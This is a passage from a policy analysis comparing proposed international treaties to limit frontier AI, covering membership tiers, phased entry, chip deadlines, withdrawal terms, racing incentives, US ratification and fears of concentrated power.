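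Belfield would also apply one standard to every state that wants to import advanced chips. His plan is unequal because of a separate partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. The partnership would absorb the remaining projects over time and only later seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by single companies or countries. But a certified state outside the partnership would probably depend on it for the most advanced models.

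*A Narrow Path* sorts AI systems, rather than countries, into tiers. ControlAI's licensing scheme would have every government apply the same three licences at the same thresholds. Miotti's treaty likewise sets one ceiling for all parties and invites all of them to review it each year. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty formally treats members alike, but it lets AI safety institutes set the threshold and trigger pauses. A member without an institute would have little influence over either decision.

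### An agreement started by middle powers

A 2025 proposal would have middle powers, countries with some economic or diplomatic weight but no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence, begin cooperating without either superpower. The proposal argues that these countries now have little choice but to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty if it wins. It argues that they would be safer working together to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

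One proposal is to borrow MIRI's rules on training, chips and research. Those rules refer to American and Chinese inspectors and to the Executive Council, but don't include the article that sets up the council, so the members would have to rewrite parts of them.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. At market exchange rates, the EU and India together would just meet both thresholds, with about 21% of GDP and 23% of the population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member moved closer to superintelligence, members would respond with targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would tie each response to a specific red line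 in advance, so that all members acted together and none faced retaliation alone.

This plan would give middle powers a say while governments are still writing the rules, which is when it matters most. But the same duties would burden some members much more than others. Until a superpower joined, the import restrictions would apply to American and Chinese AI services, which the members could not easily replace. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and says no coalition of middle powers can hope to match such sums. The Netherlands and South Korea would also lose export sales that most other members never had.

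The United States could also pressure members one at a time, starting with those that rely on it for defence. The coalition could heavily penalise any member that gave in, but the penalties would fall on the countries already under the most pressure, which might decide not to join.

Middle powers have more leverage over hardware. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea therefore matter far out of proportion to their share of GDP, yet the coalition could start without any of them. A better rule would require some of the main chip suppliers to join before the trade restrictions began.

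| Design | Rules for members | Members with the heaviest burden | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Same limits, with lighter checks at sensitive sites | The US and China, and countries that start late | The US and China, by consensus |
| Earlier draft (If Anyone Builds It) | Same limits | Much the same | All parties, and a council of 15 without vetoes |
| Global compute cap (Miotti) | Same limits | Countries with models above the ceiling | All parties, with no stated voting rule |
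| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | One standard | States without a capable regulator | A mixed board, possibly with reserved seats |
| Four institutions (Belfield) | One standard for chip importers | States that must import chips | The agency and the exporting states |
| Middle-power agreement | Same duties and penalties | States that depend on a superpower | Responses set in advance |

### What smaller states would receive

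Miotti's treaty contains the plainest promise to share benefits, but the promise is very weak. Each party undertakes to collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI around the world. The article specifies no amount, deadline or institution, so a government could attend fruitless talks for years without clearly breaking it. The benefits would also go to the whole world, so a country could receive them without joining. The treaty's ban on large AI systems is much firmer, because other parties could point to a specific model that broke it.

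The MIRI draft would let members buy chips from each other under supervision. The CTB would normally approve these sales, which is more useful to buyers than a promise to hold talks. But no one would have to sell, the Council could limit world chip production, and the CTB could order a country to switch its chips off. The draft gives members no right to use models trained by other countries. For a country that already has chips, the main benefit of joining would be permission to keep using them.

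The earlier draft would let members contribute voluntarily to one another's technical capacity and beneficial uses of safe AI. Belfield goes further by making access and benefit-sharing part of his proposed agency's mandate, though his most concrete offer is access to chips for states that meet the standard.

Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries comply, and developing countries hold half of the seats on the fund's executive committee. An AI agreement could set up a similar fund to pay for regulators and supervised data centres in developing countries, or it could reserve a fixed share of computing time for members without large data centres of their own.

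How much compensation states would want depends partly on what they believe about AI. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that agrees would see the ban itself as the main benefit, but one that doubts the danger would see mostly drawbacks, and talks or permission to keep its own chips would do little to change its mind.

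### The NPT's two classes

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other parties give up the right to nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

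The NPT bargain has been fairly successful at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. The NPT is only part of the reason so few countries have these weapons, because many also relied on American or Soviet protection.

The non-nuclear states complain mainly about disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but the five recognised powers are modernising their weapons and have set no date for giving them up. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let it expire. They also object that they must open all their nuclear material to inspection, while the five choose which civilian sites to offer.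 The trade exemption for India added to their discontent because it rewarded a country that had never joined the treaty.

In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014. Only three went forward, and in 2016 the court dismissed them for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the states involved had negotiated in good faith. The benefit-sharing clause in Miotti's treaty relies on the same kind of promise, and the treaty does not send disputes to any court.

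Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty's history suggests that states will tolerate unequal rules for decades if the rules make them safer, but will remember promises that the privileged members failed to keep.

### Whether an AI agreement should have tiers

The simplest argument for tiers is that most countries have no frontier developers to oversee. But an agreement can allow for this without sorting countries into tiers. It could require any country to set up an inspectorate once it hosts training runs above a certain size. If the agreement instead fixed a list of lightly regulated countries, developers would know where to move to avoid stricter rules.

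A different kind of tier would put the heaviest duties on the leading states. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a plan published in July recommends a deal among all the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Smaller countries would have little reason to resent this arrangement. The United States and China might fear that others would catch up during the slowdown, so they would probably soon want a limit that applied to everyone.

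A treaty with tiers like the NPT's would let a few states build AI systems that the others could not. Defenders can argue that a few careful developers are safer than many, and that the leading countries will not join an agreement that takes away their advantage. Opponents reply that every excluded country would then have a reason to try to join the privileged group, especially if AI brought as much military and economic power as its developers expect.

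Which side is right depends mostly on where the danger comes from. The nuclear powers can control their own weapons, so the NPT could reduce the danger without disarming them first. If the main risk from AI is misuse by terrorists or hostile governments, Belfield's partnership makes sense, because a trusted group of developers could reduce that risk in a similar way. But if no one can control superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues fear, the agreement would let its privileged members do what it is meant to prevent.

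## Phased entry, deadlines and exit

Few governments could meet all of these duties on the day they joined, because they would first have to pass laws, hire inspectors and find out who owns AI chips in their country. A treaty can allow for this by starting every member on light duties and moving them all to heavier ones at the same time. It can also give a newcomer extra time while older members follow the full rules. The Montreal Protocol did both. Industrialised countries cut their use of ozone-damaging chemicals in steps, and developing countries that used little of them could delay compliance by ten years.

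A newcomer can also have provisional status, following the rules before the treaty formally binds it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and promised to apply it at once, a month before the convention took effect for Syria.

Belfield describes stages for the regime as a whole, as do Scher and colleagues, but neither the MIRI draft nor Belfield's account of his agency and chip agreement gives a new member a transition period or provisional status. A state that joins Miotti's treaty late has 30 days before the treaty takes effect for it, which is too short to pass most laws. The proposal by Trager and colleagues has less need of a transition period, because a state can apply for its certificate when it is ready and loses only trade while it waits.

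### From first evaluations to trial inspections

Belfield's International AI Agency would develop in five phases. In the first, planned for 2025, AI safety institutes evaluate the generation of models that included GPT-5 and Claude 4, mainly for national security risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the second, the institutes set up secure ways to share their findings and perhaps specialise, with one studying biological risks and another the inner workings of models. In the third, governments use the international AI summits to turn the institutes' methods into common safeguards. A permanent secretariat could continue this work between summits and check whether companies keep their promises. The agency starts monitoring compliance in the fourth phase and tries out data centre inspections in the fifth.

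Belfield expects each phase to create demand for the next, and sets no date or test for moving between them. Institutes that test the same models will notice where their methods differ, and companies will not want to repeat similar tests for a dozen governments. Once governments have agreed on safeguards, they will want evidence that other governments are following them.

This is plausible for the early phases, because agreeing on methods, such as a single set of tests, saves everyone work. But companies have no similar reason to welcome inspectors. The last two phases would probably need pressure from governments, and the plan does not specify what would make governments apply it. GPT-5 and Claude 4 both came out in 2025, but the plan has no criteria for judging whether the first phase succeeded.

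The companion Secure Chips Agreement has four phases of its own. Exporting countries first register the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin this step. In the second phase, the countries record who has custody of each chip, and in the third they require security features on the chips. They refuse chips to states outside the agency only in the fourth phase.

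Importers would therefore have years of warning before they needed a certificate. Belfield sees an advantage for exporters too, since they can tighten existing export controls now and decide later whether to tie them to AI regulation. An importer could use those years to stockpile chips, although they would soon be out of date.

### Six stages toward the MIRI agreement

Appendix C of the MIRI draft describes a six-stage scenario that Scher and colleagues call hypothetical and not a recommendation. In Stage One, the American and Chinese leaders promise to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.

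In Stage Two, their officials set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential annual reports on their countries' most consequential AI systems. The reports cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations of data centres, but not model weights. Each country also announces its largest training runs in advance. Other countries can start disclosing voluntarily in the same format, which is the closest the plan comes to a lighter form of membership.

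Stage Three is for negotiating the training ban and the rules on chips and research, and for testing ways to check what chips are doing. The full agreement takes effect in Stage Four. In Stage Five, the world uses the time gained to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power. Stage Six is the safe development of superintelligence.

The appendix sets no dates or conditions for moving between stages. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take larger steps as political will grows. A condition would be most useful between Stages Three and Four, when members go from exchanging information to accepting a ban, permanent inspections and research controls all at once. An obvious condition would be a successful trial of chip monitoring. The draft does not require such a trial, perhaps because the agreement could start without one, since owners would have to switch off any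 chips that inspectors cannot check.

The slow approach is in tension with the rest of the paper. Scher and colleagues warn against waiting, partly because governments may build secret data centres. Three preparatory stages would give a government that expected a ban plenty of time to build one, though they would also give other countries' intelligence services time to look for it. Under Appendix D, governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement begins. The delay probably helps the searchers more when a site is very large, and therefore hard to hide, and helps the builders more when it is small.

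### One member's first 120 days

Suppose a founding member has a commercial data centre with 20,000 H100s and a university cluster with 64. Both are well above the 16-chip limit. Under Article V, the state has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to register and consolidate them.

The data centre can probably stay where it is, but the university's chips, perhaps eight servers, have to move, most obviously to the data centre. The state must notify the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) 14 days before the move, so by day 106. The CTB must also approve the move, and the article sets no deadline for its decision, so a careful government would ask much sooner.

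The university could not avoid the rules by putting its servers in pairs in four buildings, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster for that purpose.

The state must also submit its register of all 20,064 chips by day 120. If it submits the register on day 120, updates are due by days 210, 300 and 390.

The training ban applies throughout, but inspectors may not yet be there to check compliance. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the data centre could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest the draft allows, in 14 hours, or about 205 such runs in 120 days. The university would need six months to complete one.

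Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative that would start with the largest sites. Members would declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller ones to follow. Appendix D has a faster schedule, in which monitoring of every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents would begin on the first day. The table compares all three schedules by the number of 10²⁴ FLOP runs each site could complete before its deadline.

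| Schedule | Data centre (20,000 H100s) | University (64 H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Article V | Day 120; about 205 runs | Day 120; less than one run |
| Staged alternative | Day 40; about 68 runs | A later step with no date |
| Appendix D | Monitoring starts on day 1 | Owner reports on day 1; search for unreported clusters lasts until year 2; about four runs |

Appendix D's order is clearly better for the data centre, where a delay of even a few weeks could defeat the agreement. For the university, the result depends on its honesty. It would easily meet Article V's deadline if it reported its cluster on the first day, but if it hid the cluster, it might avoid discovery for two years, long enough to put about as much compute into a single model as DeepSeek used for R1.

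Scher and colleagues admit that a staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips. They defend it by citing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But the nuclear powers responded to that treaty by testing underground, and developers could similarly respond to a staged chip search by moving their work to small clusters.

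The agreement could avoid much of this problem by setting separate deadlines for declaring chips and moving them. Owners can list their chips in a few days, but moving them may require new buildings. The agreement could require every owner to report on the first day, forbid transfers without permission from then on, and allow months for the moves. A state that needed more time would get an extension only for construction.

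### Joining after the start

The MIRI draft has no accession procedure, and it sets its deadlines as if every state joined at the beginning. Article V counts the 120 days from the agreement's entry into force, so on a literal reading, a country that joined in the fourth year would already have missed the deadline. This is surely an oversight. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by counting the deadline for declarations from the date the convention "enters into force for" each individual state.

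When Syria joined that convention, the convention's Executive Council gave it until mid-2014 to eliminate its chemical weapons, and the last of its declared chemicals left the country that June. Inspectors later found the declaration incomplete, and a UN-backed investigation held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. The short deadline worked for the weapons Syria admitted to having, but finding the rest depended on inspections and intelligence, as it would with hidden AI chips.

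Provisional status could make late entry safer. An applicant could declare its chips, stop moving them and admit inspectors as soon as it applied, while its parliament debated ratification. It would receive new chips from members only after the CTB had confirmed the count. This would give the applicant a reason to declare its chips quickly and honestly, and members would not have to trust it during the months when hiding chips would be easiest.

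### Leaving the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement has no expiry date. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard language in arms control treaties. The withdrawing party must give the CTB 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing state must help the CTB and the members of the Executive Council ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. The country in the example would have to hand over all 20,064 of its chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. The draft defines advanced chips so broadly that, read literally, it could make a departing country give up the factories that supply its car industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms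 go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A former member could also still face Protective Actions, including military strikes.

A small country that imports its chips would have little to gain by leaving on these terms, but they would be very hard to apply to the United States or China. Until its withdrawal took effect, either could veto the Council's approval of who receives the hardware. Afterwards, the Council might have only one member. Scher and colleagues note that the INF missile treaty also had unlimited duration. The United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia later announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

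A long notice period is useful only if the departing state lets inspectors stay. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993 and suspended that notice one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It had already expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. Other governments had more than three years to respond but failed to prevent the test. If a country with 20,000 H100s expelled the CTB's inspectors, it could complete a prohibited training run by the next day.

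### Deciding when the limits should end

Treaties usually specify how a party can leave, but not how to tell when the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, only suggests possible criteria, including a consensus on methods for aligning superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored AI project.

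Above all, Finke wants a condition for relaxing the limits to reflect the real danger. It should also leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and, ideally, have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to the danger. A council of AI safety experts could assess the danger better, but governments might disagree with it about how to weigh mass unemployment against extinction. AI accidents are also easy to count, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause them on purpose.

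Companies would also have a strong incentive to pass whatever test the agreement set. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total without any of them getting harmful answers on all ten test cases. In a public challenge, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits on the basis of the first result would have been premature.

Finke therefore recommends starting the limits immediately and choosing the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which states agreed to study ozone depletion before the Montreal Protocol set any limits.

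A five-year term would be easier for a doubtful government to accept than an unlimited one, but it also changes who benefits from a deadlock. Under the MIRI draft, the ban continues unless both the United States and China agree to relax it. Under Finke's plan, the agreement would presumably lapse if the parties could not even agree on an extension, so the least cautious government could end the limits by refusing every proposal. Finke also warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand.

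Finke assumes a cap on training compute alone and expects algorithms and data to keep improving, so the limits would loosen in practice even without a decision to loosen them. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, about half of what Grok 4 used.

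### How much notice a party should give

Finke would let a party leave after four months, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft, because the two plans guard against different dangers. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre. Members need to be free to act before it catches up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues worry more about the member that leaves, and want enough time to remove its hardware.

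| Agreement | Duration | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until the end of 1936, then until a party ends it | Two years |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, with possible extensions | Six months |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years |
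| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Unlimited | 12 months, with surrender of hardware |
| Compute limit (Finke) | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but its Article X says three.

Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty could build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty better supports a fixed term without early exits, because any party could end it without giving a reason once its initial term was nearly over. Japan gave notice in 1934.

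States might be able to leave a treaty even if it has no withdrawal clause. Under the 1969 convention on the law of treaties, they can generally leave only if the other parties consent or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress in AI might qualify, but the convention requires a change that the parties did not foresee. That would be hard to claim if negotiators had discussed this scenario.

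### Building up and then leaving

A country could use membership to prepare a breakout. Under the MIRI draft, the CTB would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, so a country with no data centres could join, buy 20,000 H100s and then give notice of withdrawal. The draft's main safeguards are the Council's controls on chip-making equipment and chip production, because Scher and colleagues worry more about factories than about chips, which usually last only a few years.

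These safeguards work against a slow build-up of industry but do much less against a state that moves quickly. The 20,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, in about two months. Approving chip sales by default makes joining attractive, but the CTB could reasonably release chips to a new member in batches, sending more as inspectors confirmed how it was using the earlier ones.

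Scher and colleagues list stronger measures they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. New chips could be designed to work only with continuing approval from several members. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. Hosting abroad needs no new chip technology, so it could start soonest. But the host would have to resist pressure from both superpowers, and a country that depended on AI for its hospitals or banks would be giving another government power over them.

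A simpler change would require a departing state to switch off its covered clusters on the day it gives notice and hand them over during the following 12 months. A state determined to cheat could refuse, but its refusal would be visible within hours. Under the present text, it can keep its chips running for most of the year without breaking any rule.

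## Would governments accept the terms?

Scher and colleagues do not expect any government to adopt their agreement soon. They describe it as an end goal, to have ready if world leaders become alarmed enough to want it. They also list its drawbacks, which are much the same ones an opponent would raise. The world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and authoritarian governments might find new ways to abuse power.

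Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is worse. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They call even a 10% chance unacceptable, since societies routinely take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. But a government can doubt the 10% estimate without being reckless, because most respondents put the chance lower, and estimates of reactor accidents rest on decades of engineering data that nobody has for superintelligence.

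Proponents of a halt also hope that governments with other worries, such as mass unemployment or war, will support it. Such worries might bring in more countries, but a government mainly worried about jobs has easier options than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals set a threshold for training compute, provide for revising it, and regulate the developers above it. The threshold at which regulation begins ranges from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti's treaty to 10²⁵ FLOP in PauseAI's plan, a ten-thousandfold difference. Thresholds look politically feasible, because the EU already has one in law. Testing the models above them is harder, because researchers still regard evaluation as an immature science and governments could not yet agree on what the tests prove. Scholefield and colleagues therefore combine measures that governments could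 start on immediately with a structure that can change as research advances.

### What governments have accepted so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. A party must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also assess risks, give people a way to complain about serious harm, and consider banning uses it finds incompatible with human rights. For most private companies, a party can either apply the treaty's rules or take other measures with the same aim.

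The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The treaty excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to national security work, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could train a frontier model and use it for secret military work without being covered by the treaty. The American signature did not commit the United States to the treaty, because the Biden administration left office without ratifying it.

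AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as its first members. They share research and run joint tests, starting with an exercise on a Meta model. Each institute decides what to contribute, and membership gives it no power over developers. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would turn a network like this one into a body that could trigger a pause, which would ask much more of governments than the current network does, even if the members were the same.

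China has built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, warning that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. It launched a year later with 29 signatory countries, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Li mainly offered members cooperation and access to technology, and did not ask them to limit training or admit inspectors.

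In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI of every kind. The talks are therefore not specifically about the superintelligence that the MIRI draft would ban. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

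According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's Xinhua news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had announced a narrower understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

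The voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026 places no requirements on other states. Six technology companies signed it with Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The auditors could do some of the work that the Conditional Treaty assigns to accredited firms, but a company that dislikes their findings can leave the accord.

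| Arrangement | Participants | What a participant must do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States and the EU | Protect human rights when using AI, assess risks, report to the other parties | Treaty with broad exemptions |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at launch | Share research and join tests as it chooses | Voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Cooperate on developing AI and widening access to it | Depends on the founding terms |
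| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Attend talks and report serious incidents | Political promise |
| White House accord | Six companies | Keep internal controls and hire an outside auditor | Voluntary |

A government can do most of this without changing what its companies build. None of these arrangements commits the United States or China to accept a compute cap, foreign inspectors or an outside body that can pause training. But the two governments have begun on the easier parts of MIRI's six-stage scenario. The Shenzhen understanding resembles the leaders' promises in Stage One, and the incident channel belongs to Stage Two. The governments have not agreed to the more demanding part of Stage Two, an annual confidential report on each country's most important AI systems and data centres.

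### The gains from racing

Bessent stated the main objection to restraint in June 2026, when he called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for America (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told the UN in September that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). On this view, a treaty would make the leading country give up its greatest advantage.

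A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth 0, and a dependable agreement that stops both sides is worth 50. Racing leads to a catastrophe with probability *p*, which costs the country C. If there is no catastrophe, the country wins with probability *w*. The agreement is then the better choice whenever

*p* > (100*w* − 50) ÷ (100*w* + C).

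The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| Chance of winning | Risk that justifies stopping if C = 100 | Risk that justifies stopping if C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | Any |
| 60% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 23.1% | 4.1% |

Two equal rivals should stop if racing carries any risk of catastrophe. A country that is 80% sure of winning should keep racing at MIRI's figure of a 10% risk if it thinks a catastrophe would be about as bad as victory would be good. It should stop if it thinks a catastrophe would be ten times worse than that. Trump's confidence in the American lead therefore matters as much as his opinion of the danger. If Scher and colleagues are right that the leading Chinese company was only about six months behind in 2025, he may be overconfident.

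A country that expects to lose the AI race should want an agreement even if AI is perfectly safe. The positions China and the United States took at the Security Council in September fit this pattern. CNews reported that the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation, while the American one opposed global governance and handing responsibility to international organisations. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly. Washington can easily read the Chinese position as an attempt to slow down the leader. Given China's incentive, that suspicion seems reasonable even if Beijing is sincere about the risks.

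Scher and colleagues reply that the racers are caught in a collective action problem, in which each might stop if the rest did. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. Scher and colleagues also think there is nothing to win, because nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that believed this would replace the 100 in the calculation with a large loss, and would want an agreement however far ahead it was.

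The calculation also assumes that both sides keep to the agreement. If one side might cheat undetected, the agreement is worth less than 50 to the other. Much of the technology needed to detect cheating is still years away, so the reply to the racing objection works best for limits that inspectors can already check, such as those on the largest data centres.

### Ratification and the US Senate

A US president who wanted a treaty would still need two-thirds of the senators present to approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need many votes from both parties.

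| Agreement | Year | Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF missile treaty | 1988 | 93–5 | Approved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74–26 | Approved |
| Nuclear test ban | 1999 | 48–51 | Rejected |
| New START | 2010 | 71–26 | Approved |
| Disability rights convention | 2012 | 61–38 | Five votes short |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | 2022 | 69–27 | Approved |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful comparison because it lets foreign inspectors into private American factories. The US chemical industry supported it, but AI companies might not support a treaty that stopped their main work. Congress also limited the inspections. The 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and American conditions forbid inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. Similar conditions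 on an AI treaty would make challenge inspections almost useless in the country with the most frontier developers, and China would surely demand the same exemption.

A treaty would currently face opposition from the president before it reached the Senate. VOA quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Miotti, who campaigns for a treaty, concedes in Persuasion that Washington has little interest in international cooperation. He replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that the coalition for a ban is broader than it looks. In 2025, its supporters included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

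None of the three members of this unusual alliance has a vote in the Senate. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have also warned about superintelligence and called for binding limits, but they cannot make the United States join either. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The House does not vote on treaties, but it would vote on the laws needed to carry them out.

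A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by submitting an agreement to both houses of Congress as ordinary legislation. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with a 61–38 Senate vote that would have been too narrow for a treaty. A president can also make some agreements alone, but the next president can abandon them alone too. President Obama agreed to the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme without a Senate vote, and President Trump left it in 2018. No government would give up its chips for an American commitment that might last only until the next presidential election.

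Under both alternatives, Congress would still have to pass laws to license developers, move privately owned chips and restrict research, and courts could strike down some of those laws. Congress would have much less to do under a milder agreement, such as one that only required sharing incident reports.

Senate ratification is a serious obstacle, but how serious depends greatly on who is president. Ronald Reagan had built his career on opposing the Soviet Union, and his missile treaty with the Soviets received 93 votes. If Trump decided that he needed an AI treaty, he would probably face less resistance from Republicans than a Democratic president would.

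### Too much power in one place

Some opponents fear the agency more than they fear AI. The investor Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* in 2025 that people's default answer to dangers like AI is one-world government, which would mean controlling every computer down to the keystroke. No blueprint goes that far, and the MIRI draft does not cover personal computers.

Thiel's worry still has some basis, because the draft spares home computers only by restricting research, which requires governments to monitor scientists. A repressive government would get a list of its AI researchers, a reason to question them and internationally approved grounds for banning publications. It could already do all this, but the treaty would make it harder for other governments to object. The draft's asylum for whistleblowers would help some of those researchers, but only if they could leave the country.

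Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave a reason to agree when he told the Human Rights Council that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI," as Kumari reported in *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity*. He wants binding rules and independent verification. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also warned that power is moving from states to a few companies and people, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

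Leaving companies alone does not keep power dispersed, but several competing companies, each subject to some government, may still be safer than two governments that can together switch off everyone's chips. Which is safer depends on who controls the agency, and the drafts differ greatly on that.

The objection also applies to some designs much more than others. An inspectorate such as the IAEA has no weapons, and it can report a violation but cannot arrest anyone. The MAGIC proposal would put all advanced AI development in one facility, and Belfield's partnership would gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Whoever ran either one would control the most powerful AI as well as the rules for everyone else. A government worried about concentrated power could support an inspectorate and still refuse to create a joint laboratory.

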